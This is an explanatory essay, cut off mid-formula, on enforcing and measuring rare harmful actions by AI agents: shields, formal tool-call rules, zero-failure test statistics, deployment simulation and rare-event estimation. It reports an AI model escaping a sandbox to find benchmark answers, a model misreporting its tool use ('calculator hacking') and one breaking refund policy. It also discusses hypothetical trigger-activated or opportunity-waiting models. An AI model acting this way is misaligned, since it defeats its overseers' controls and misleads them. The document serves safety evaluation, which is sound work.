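In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. A *shield* is a program that checks the agent's actions before they take effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to use a shield. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe.

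*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) expresses a shield as a function S(s, a) that equals 1 if action a is safe in state s and 0 if it is not. If π(a|s) is the agent's own probability of choosing the action, the probability with the shield is

π(a|s) · S(s, a) / Z,

where Z is the total probability of the safe actions. Suppose an agent would delete a file with probability 0.1%, archive it with 60% and ask the user with 39.9%. A shield that forbids deletion changes these to 0%, 60.06% and 39.94%. The result for deletion is exactly zero whatever the agent's own probability was, so no prompt can raise it. If no action is safe, Z is zero and the formula cannot be used, so a default policy takes over.

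Alshiekh and colleagues use a water tank to show why a shield has to plan ahead. The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds after it opens.

A shield that enforces only the rule about the valve makes the probability of closing it too early exactly zero, but can cause the tank to overflow as a result. Suppose the agent opens the valve at 95 litres and, in the worst case, the tank holds 97 litres a second later. Closing the valve then would break the rule, so the shield only permits the agent to leave it open. Two seconds after that, the volume reaches 101 litres, which exceeds the tank's capacity of 100.

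The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues compute avoids this problem by preventing the valve from opening above 93 litres. If the valve opens at or below that level, three seconds of maximum inflow bring the tank to at most 99 litres. The method finds such limits by computing the set of states from which the agent can always avoid harm, whatever the environment does. The shield then blocks any action that might take the agent out of that set.

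The proof holds only if the description of the environment is correct. If the inflow can reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the total to 102. The shield also has to stay on after training, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the unsafe actions. In one version of the method, when the agent picks an unsafe action, the shield substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives the reward as if its own action had been carried out. The agent may then learn to choose unsafe actions, which is harmless only while the shield stays on.

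Some shields allow some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to cross a slippery simulated cliff next to lava, with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. These shields give a small rate, whereas a threshold of zero, which the same paper uses in a second environment, is meant to give an exact zero. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) reports that calculating a shield in advance becomes exponentially harder as the environment grows, and proposes calculating the risks of only the next possible actions while the agent is running.

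### Enforced rules for language-model agents

Nobody has a complete model of what an office agent with web access might encounter, so work on language-model agents mostly applies formal rules to tool calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that compares each proposed call with the record of earlier calls and the current state of the data. One rule requires the agent to identify a customer before it looks up an order. If a call would break a rule, the software rejects it and has the model generate another, up to a set number of attempts.

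In simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The evidence for this compliance goes beyond the test results, because the software checks every call before it runs. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Some of that gain could come from the way it was measured, since a task completed by breaking a rule did not count.

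The guarantee covers the rule as written, which may differ from the rule people intended. In one test, a customer wanted a refund sent to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card. The shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal even though its instructions included the policy, and Agent-C stopped it. But for gift cards, the formal rule checks only that the name of the payment method contains "gift_card". Something else has to check that the card exists and belongs to the customer.

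Some policies cannot be enforced exactly. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines software that must allow or block each action before it happens. Such software can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient by keeping a running total, but it cannot enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. It must allow or block the payment before it can check whether a confirmation follows, and it cannot reverse the payment afterwards.

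A ban on emailing personal information to strangers is different because a fallible judge has to decide what counts as personal information. If the judge misses 1% of violations, the ban cuts their rate a hundredfold but not to zero. Ray shows that a statistical guarantee based on ordinary examples does not hold against an attacker who rewrites the text the judge sees. A stricter judge blocks more legitimate emails, and in the extreme case the required guarantee can be met only by blocking everything.

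The enforcing software must also be beyond the agent's reach. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and places the checks entirely outside it. The checks still work when a prompt makes the model misbehave, because they do not depend on the model recognising an attack. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) takes a similar approach but states its assumptions explicitly. The agent must not be able to choose its own policy, pretend to be another agent or bypass the checks, and the policy must state the intended limits accurately.

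In 2026, Kimi K3 got past a barrier of this kind by using a configuration flaw to reach the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). Constantin reports that it went looking for the benchmark's answers. Blocking a list of bad destinations protects only against those someone thought of. The security firm that revealed the incident advised evaluators to deny all network access by default instead, according to Paganini's *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*.

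Strict enforcement can also slow down agents that would have behaved well. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) tested a shield on tool calls from a small language model, and no shielded run reached the prohibited state, with or without an injected attack. In a larger experiment with a scripted planner, enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

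The following table compares the methods.

| Means | Kind of zero | What it assumes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Small rate, often an observed zero | Deployment inputs resemble the tested ones | A prompt narrows the score gap |
| Truncated sampling | Zero for discarded tokens on one input | The unwanted token stays outside the set the software keeps | A small change of input brings the token back |
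| Greedy decoding | Either 0 or 1 on each input | The unwanted token never ranks first | A trigger works every time |
| Filtering training data | Lower success rate, possibly an observed zero | The filter finds the material and general skills cannot replace it | The agent works out the missing knowledge or reads it in its input |
| Unlearning | Lower success rate, possibly an observed zero | Nobody trains the model further | Fine-tuning restores the knowledge |
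| Withholding tools or permissions | Exact zero for a precisely defined action | No remaining tool can perform the action, and the software is correct | A script or configuration error opens another way |
| Shield or formal rules | Exact zero for what the rules exclude, or a small rate if they rely on a risk threshold or fallible judge | The rules and the model of the environment are correct, and the agent cannot bypass the checks | The rules permit a harmful action |

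## What a test with no failures shows

Unless software outside the model blocks an action completely, a developer has to judge these methods by running the agent and counting how often the action occurs. The best possible result is zero occurrences. Medical researchers have to interpret the same result when no patient in a small trial suffers a serious side effect, and their standard calculation also works for agents.

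### The highest rate that fits a clean record

Suppose an agent takes the undesired action with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability that it gets through n trials without taking the action is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 1% of the time would get through 100 trials without a failure in 37% of cases, so passing 100 trials does not rule out a failure rate of 1%. The same agent would get through 500 trials without a failure in fewer than 1% of cases.

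Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time solves the equation (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the solution, known as the 95% upper confidence limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When n is large, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This shortcut is called the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for series of more than 30 patients, as a reminder to surgeons who claim zero deaths or complications.

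| Clean trials | 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |

The true rate may be far below the 95% upper limit, so the limit is not an estimate of the rate. Nor is there a 95% probability that the rate lies below the limit. If someone tests twenty agents whose true rates are all exactly at the limit, on average one will pass with no failures, and a developer who publishes only that result will mislead readers.

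The upper limit rises to about 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which splits the permitted error between an upper and a lower limit. At 95% confidence, this gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n for a test with no failures, so published limits are comparable only if they follow the same convention.

Small tests can be enough when the tolerable rate is high. Carter and Woolson discuss a cancer drug that was expected to cause permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the rate with that treatment is below 31% at 90% confidence. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an AI evaluation tool that made no false detections in 20 components. The upper limit on its false detection rate was 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance set in advance,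 so the tool passed without any claim that the rate was zero.

How much a clean record should change someone's mind depends on which harm rates they are comparing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies Bayes' rule to AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to have a harm rate of 1% or 0.5%. After 520 clean answers, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 44%, while a single harmful answer among the 520 would raise it to 61%. Kaur concludes that benchmarks can support claims about common harms but not about very rare ones. When one rate is twice the other and the higher is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds of the higher rate.

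### From the limit to a deployment

If an undesired action has the same probability p on each of N occasions, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A million trials without a failure put the upper limit on p at three in a million. At that rate, a billion actions would include about 3,000 failures, and the chance of having none would be practically zero. The true rate may be much lower, but the test alone cannot show that.

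The chance of a future failure depends on how the exposure compares with the length of the test. If the failure rate is at the upper limit, the chance of getting through N further occasions without a failure is 0.05^(N/n). *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a less pessimistic calculation, which starts from a mathematical representation of complete ignorance about the failure rate and updates it with the clean record. After a clean test of length t₀, the chance of surviving a further period t is then t₀/(t₀ + t).

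| Deployment compared with the test | Chance of a failure at the 95% upper limit | Chance of a failure according to Littlewood and Strigini |
|---|---|---|
| A hundredth as long | 3% | 1% |
| A tenth as long | 26% | 9% |
| Equally long | 95% | 50% |
| Ten times as long | Over 99.9% | 91% |
| A thousand times as long | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

A test with no failures therefore gives strong assurance only for a deployment much shorter than the test, but widely used agents are deployed for much longer than they are tested.

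### What software engineers found

Engineers who put computers into aircraft and trains met this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini cite a common aviation requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. At that rate, 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years. By their formula, an engineer who starts with no knowledge of a system's reliability and wants even odds that it will run for the next billion hours without failure must first see it do so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

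Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

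An AI agent needs as many trials as a flight computer, although it is easier to copy. To bring the upper limit down to one failure in a billion tasks, a developer needs three billion tasks without a failure, which would cost $300 million at an assumed ten cents each. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. An agent that makes one important decision a month is therefore much better suited to assurance by testing than one that runs commands all day.

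Finding and fixing failures improves a system but does not remove the problem. Common faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and matters less. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units as total testing time went from 6,380 to 74,364. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired system depends on a long run without failures after the repair. By the same reasoning, trials run before an AI model's last round of training tested a different system.

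Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, coincident failures were far more common than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens because some inputs are hard for every version. Butler and Finelli point out that showing joint failures are rare enough would require the same enormous test engineers had hoped to avoid. A developer faces the same difficulty when multiplying an agent's failure rate by the miss rate of a model that monitors it.

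Very low failure rates may still be attainable. Littlewood and Strigini mention telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. They claim that nobody can demonstrate such reliability in advance by testing alone. If the goal is a median time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, nearly all the confidence has to come from other sources, such as knowledge of the design. A good track record adds only a little. Under their assumptions, after ten successes in ten uses of a development method, the probability that the next use succeeds is 11/12, or 92%. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* says that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises the difficulty, although the standard recommends probabilistic testing.

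### Trials that depend on one another

All these calculations assume independent trials. Suppose a tester runs 100 office tasks 1,000 times each and sees no deletion. If all 100,000 runs were independent, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.003%. But a fault like Agent A's depends on a trigger phrase, so repeating the same task adds no evidence about it. For that fault, the test contains only 100 trials, and the limit is 3%.

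Readers cannot always make this correction from published results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined examples of zero or near-zero results from AI developers. OpenAI's example came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's counted tasks, and the model had up to 30 attempts to solve each one. In a report on Google's Gemini, the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30 depending on the task. Readers cannot simply use any of these counts as n in the formula. The audit selected one example per developer, so it does not show how common the problem is.

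When harm takes several steps, the risk also depends on whether a failed attempt costs the agent its progress. Testers often split a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four milestones, where the agent has failed ten times at each. They calculate how many attempts it could make in deployment before the chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

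The forty failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% at every milestone. At that rate, an agent that has to start over after a failure has about a 6 in 100,000 chance of getting the four successes in a row it needs from any given starting point. If the agent keeps its progress, it only needs four successes in total, and the probability of reaching four is above 1% after eleven attempts. Agents that save files or keep passwords between attempts are closer to the second case.

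The calculation also assumes that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than in the test, whatever happened in earlier steps. A hidden common cause can break this assumption. Suppose that in one deployment in ten, some condition lets the agent succeed at every step, and that it otherwise always fails. When each step is tested from a fresh start, the agent succeeds 10% of the time. Multiplying the rates for two steps gives 1%, but the agent completes both 10% of the time.

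### Graders that miss failures

A test can have zero recorded failures because the grader missed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were as well as how many patients took part. If a grader catches a share s of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 3/(s·n), so missing half of them doubles the limit. If the grader never recognises a certain kind of failure, such as overwriting a file with blank pages, the test gives no upper limit for that kind.

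Developers have to estimate the grader's miss rate from known failures, using the same formula. A grader that catches 50 out of 50 could still miss up to 5.8% of failures, at 95% confidence. If a developer has only five examples of a rare action and the grader catches them all, it could still miss up to 45%. Developers can add invented examples to enlarge the sample, but these may be easier to recognise than real failures.

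False alarms cause a different problem. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a formula for the rate at which an imperfect judge will flag outputs. If the judge catches a share t of the real failures and wrongly flags a share f of the acceptable outputs, then

flagged rate = f + (t − f) · p.

Suppose an LLM judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs. It will flag 1.089% of outputs from an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks, and 1% from an agent that never fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) builds on a correction from medical screening that calculates the failure rate from the flagged rate and the judge's error rates. But if the judge's true false-alarm rate is 0.9% instead of 1%, the same flagged rate implies a failure rate of about 0.2% instead of 0.1%. People can check the flagged outputs and discard the false alarms, but they will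 still not find the failures the judge missed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that researchers routinely report raw judge scores without a correction or a confidence interval.

### One sample per input

Sampling one output for each of many inputs is a good way to estimate an average failure rate, because every trial uses a new input, but it provides very little information about any particular input. With n = 1, the upper limit on the failure rate for that input is 95%, so a model that gives one safe answer to a harmful request could still comply with it nearly every time. This matters when people can repeat the request.

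Angell and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the difference on 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They used no jailbreaks. For each request, they drew one answer with greedy decoding and then 10,000 at a temperature of 1. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

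| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy sample | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them once each request had about 1,000 samples. The table's 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, not the share of answers that were harmful. The remaining 26% of requests are not certain to be safe, because 10,000 clean samples only put an upper limit of 0.03% on the chance of a harmful answer each time the request is made.

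With so many samples, even rare errors by the judge could matter a great deal. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, false alarms alone would put about 63% of the requests in the last column. They are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Olmo's low figure means that false alarms, if spread evenly over requests, could occur at most about once in 50,000 of its answers. However, the judge may make more mistakes on another model's style of writing. The percentages also come from written answers by fairly small open models, so they do not carry over to the actions of current agents.

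### Replaying real conversations

Because a failure rate depends on the inputs, Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI gets such cases from its own records. The team takes real conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a random user message and has the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. After release, the team grades real conversations in the same way and compares the rates of misbehaviour with those from the simulation.

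The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and left out business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 categories the team tracked, eleven were for forbidden content, such as hate, and most of the rest were for misaligned conduct, such as lying about tool use. The team revised its predictions for GPT-5.4 after release to reflect improvements to the simulation, but finalized them before looking at the real rates.

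OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and observed rates of misbehaviour across 60 combinations of category and model. This shows that the method distinguishes common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour well, but the rates span several orders of magnitude, so the correlation can be this high even if a few predictions are badly wrong. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be predicted as about 15 or 7.

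The team compared the method with OpenAI's existing tests, which use conversations chosen because earlier models misbehaved in them. Those tests covered only forbidden content. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 12 times, and the existing tests did so 7 times. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 gave a closer prediction than the simulation in 9 of the 20 categories, and the simulation did no better than this assumption on the average score that the team had chosen in advance. The simulation was most useful for larger changes, where it beat the assumption in 8 of 11 categories.

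The simulation's worst prediction was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team found that an audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so assuming the same rate for GPT-5.4 would have given an estimate that was too low by a factor of only about three.

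Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimated that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfectly realistic environment. They suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, a problem they say they have since fixed.

The miss shows that the rule of three can give too low an upper limit when the test is unrealistic. At the simulated rate, a test of 50,000 replies would have had a 43% chance of containing no calculator hacking. The rule of three would then have given an upper limit of 6 per 100,000, while the real rate was almost six times that. A larger sample from the same simulator would not have fixed this, because it would only have estimated the simulated rate more precisely.

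### Agents and rare failures

The main study simulated only one reply per conversation, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, each affecting the next. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so in a separate experiment Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tool results. They tested GPT-5.5 this way, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's programming agent.

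In a test of realism, a model saw one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services. This is encouraging, but the test measures whether typical runs look real, not whether the simulator reproduces the unusual circumstances that cause rare failures. The original run also helps the simulator less when the new model takes a very different path, as it might in an unprecedented failure. Even with perfect realism, 120,000 clean runs would leave an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 40,000.

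Outside researchers usually have no access to such records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the simulation with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were often within a factor of three of the real rates. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected to agents, including calculator hacking, than for the others. Old chats contain few of the long tasks and tool results that agents now encounter.

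A test can still miss rare failures when its inputs are realistic. Before examining real conversations with GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misalignment would appear in them at a rate of 0.00286% or more. For their sample of about 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would give a lower limit of 0.00043%. The team's threshold is higher because they assumed that the audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new kinds with a 5% chance overall of missing any of them. Under these assumptions, each kind would have to occur about 20 times on average in a sample of that size.

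The audit found no new kind of undesired behaviour. But little evidence supports the assumption that it would notice any behaviour that occurred ten times. The main evidence is the retrospective detection of calculator hacking, which was fairly common. A behaviour just below the ten-occurrence threshold could still occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies.

OpenAI states that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could include more conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then correct for the bias, an approach related to importance sampling.

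## Estimating probabilities too small to observe

According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), reliably estimating even a probability of one in 100,000 by counting takes about a million samples, nearly all of them without the event. Physicists and chemists have methods for estimating the probability of such rare events, and researchers have begun adapting them to language models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as "still in its infancy".

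These methods can estimate far smaller probabilities than counting can, but most depend on an assumption about behaviour nobody has observed. None can show that a probability is zero, and some return zero just because they found no instances of the action.

Some of the methods estimate how likely an undesired output is on one fixed input, which is what a tester needs to know about Agent B. Others estimate how likely a randomly drawn input is to cause that output, which is what a tester needs to know about Agent A and its trigger phrase.

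### Sampling from a less safe model

To measure how often a model gives a rare harmful answer, a tester can draw answers from a less safe version of the model, which gives such answers often, and then correct for the difference. This is *importance sampling*. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x to a certain request, and q(x) the probability that the less safe version does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. For k answers x₁ to xₖ drawn from the less safe version,

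estimate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The ratio p/q is the *weight* of an answer. Suppose an agent can delete a folder only by writing one particular command, which it does in one run out of 100,000 on average. A less safe version writes the command in one run out of ten. In 1,000 runs of the less safe version, the command appears about 100 times, each time with a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001. The weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives about 0.00001, the correct probability. The typical error is about 10%. Reaching the same precision with the original agent would take about 11 million runs.

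The average of many such estimates approaches the true probability if the less safe version can produce every harmful answer the original can. A single estimate may still be badly wrong if the two models tend to misbehave in different ways. Suppose the original agent also deletes the folder through a Python script, with probability one in 20,000, and the less safe version writes this script no more often than the original. In about 95% of tests with 1,000 runs, the script never appears, and the estimate is a sixth of the true probability. In most of the other tests, the script appears once, with a weight of 1, and raises the estimate to about 17 times the true value.

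Angell and colleagues developed a version of this method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the study that drew 10,000 answers to each harmful request. They create the less safe model by steering the original, which means adding a vector to its internal activations as it writes. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless examples. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but it also makes the text less like what the original would write, so the weights vary more. To limit this, they blend the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. An automated search picks the settings that should give the most stable estimates.

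For the 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 steered answers generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary ones. Overall, Angell and colleagues report similar accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and invented facts, and it helped most where the misbehaviour was rarest.

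However, the comparison on harmful requests excluded every request for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful. Developers most need an estimate for those requests, and the comparison gives no evidence that the estimates are accurate for them. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was five in a trillion, which is too small to check by counting harmful answers in any practical number of samples.

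The team also had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to attack the model under test. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 0.0, but for one of the rewordings it was 14%. A tester who estimated only the original wording would have missed the risk from a small change of phrase.

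The formula gives zero if the judge flags none of the steered answers. The rule of three then limits only how often the steered model gives harmful answers. To get an upper limit for the original model, a tester also needs a cap on the weights. If no answer can have a weight above W, the 95% upper limit is about 3W/k. An equal blend of the two models' token probabilities keeps the weight below 2 for each token, but that allows a weight of up to 2¹⁰⁰ for an answer of 100 tokens, which makes the limit useless.

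Long agent runs make the weights harder to control. If the steered model makes each of 200 tokens 10% more likely than the original does, the weight of the whole text is about one in 190 million. When weights differ this much, a few runs can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers, although they give a formula for longer conversations. Their method also needs access to the model's parameters, and it doesn't count any harm that the judge misses.

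### Extrapolating from activations

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) varied the input instead of the output. They used transformers with one, two or four layers, which are tiny by current standards, and greedy decoding, so a given input always led to the same output. A particular next token stood in for the undesired action. They selected tokens that the models output for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, as measured in 4.3 billion runs. They then had each method estimate these probabilities using only about 65,000 runs.

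Importance sampling can also estimate these probabilities. It draws input tokens that favour the target output more often than they would normally occur, then corrects the estimate for the change. But the estimate is zero unless at least one sampled input produces the output.

*Activation extrapolation* works without such an input by fitting a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and calculating how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the output. A simple version uses the margin, the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. With greedy decoding, the model picks the target when the margin is above zero. Suppose the margin averages −10 over 65,000 inputs, with a standard deviation of 2, and never reaches zero. Zero is five standard deviations above the average, so if the margin is normally distributed, the estimated probability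 is about three in ten million.

Now suppose one input in 100,000 contains a trigger that raises the average margin on those inputs to zero. The true probability is a little over five in a million, about 18 times the estimate. A sample of 65,000 inputs has roughly an even chance of containing no triggers, and one or two would barely change the sample's average or standard deviation. The fitted curve therefore describes ordinary inputs well but doesn't account for the triggers, which cause most of the failures.

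Wu and Hilton had more success with a method they call Quadratic Logit Decomposition. It splits each set of activations near the end of the network into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. 65,000 inputs thus give more than four billion artificial combinations, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the target token.

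Suppose the model outputs the token only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual on one input in 10,000. The sample contains six or seven examples of each, so the method estimates a probability of one in 100 million even if no input in the sample has both. That estimate is correct if the parts are independent. If a common cause makes them unusual together, the true probability could be as high as one in 10,000. The method chooses parts that are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, especially in extreme cases.

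In the experiments, importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The normal curve did barely better than giving every token the same best guess. Several methods often returned zero, where the error measure is undefined, so Wu and Hilton had to adjust the estimates before scoring them.

They still see a reason to pursue extrapolation. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. If a model computed this function, nobody could feasibly find an input that produced a chosen string, so importance sampling would almost certainly return zero. Treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of one in 2²⁵⁶ for the probability of that string.

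### Why such tiny probabilities might matter

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, is interested even in probabilities as small as one in 10⁴⁰ because a change in the inputs can multiply them enormously. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a catastrophe that requires 20 features inside a model to be active at the same time. If each feature is independently active on one input in 100, the probability of catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. The probability rises to (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, if the inputs change so that each feature is active half of the time, and to 1 if some situation activates all 20.

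*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it forged news articles from that year, but a capable model might spot an inconsistency, such as an implausible president. Hilton suggests randomising the names and other details, in the hope that at least a few of the possible articles would convince the model. If three neurons each check one detail, and the model misbehaves when all three are active, an estimator that looks inside the model could detect this danger even if the testers never produced a convincing article.

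The Alignment Research Center argues that a rough estimate could be enough for this purpose. A harmless model would almost never carry out a complicated catastrophe by accident, but a model waiting for an opportunity would sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity. The probability of catastrophe could therefore be much higher for the second model, even if tiny for both. This argument requires a detector that has some chance of recognising each kind of catastrophe, and nobody yet knows how to build one.

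ARC also describes serious problems with its own approach, which models the activations one layer at a time. Suppose a network calculates the same unpredictable yes-or-no value in two successive layers and checks whether the results match. They always match, but a method that doesn't track how the network calculated the first value treats the two as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match. If a catastrophe required twenty such checks to pass, the method would estimate its probability at about one in a million, even though it would happen every time.

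Another of ARC's examples shows why an estimate cannot settle whether a probability is exactly zero. Suppose a function either returns 0 on all N possible inputs or returns 1 on exactly one of them. The two cases are equally likely, and telling them apart would take an impractical amount of computation. A reasonable estimate of the probability that the function returns 1 on a random input is 1/(2N). But the true probability is either 0 or 1/N, so the estimate is wrong in both cases.

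The practical benefit of looking inside the model remains unproven. Hilton said in October 2025 that methods based on finding inputs were still ahead, and that his team had turned to theoretical work on simpler networks. Even a perfect estimator would need the right input distribution. If a model takes the undesired action only in situations that the testers' distribution does not include, the estimate can be correct for that distribution and still miss the danger.

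### Reaching a rare event in stages

*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. It needs a score that measures how close a sample has come to the event. If L₁ to Lₘ are increasing levels of the score, and reaching Lₘ means that the event has happened, then

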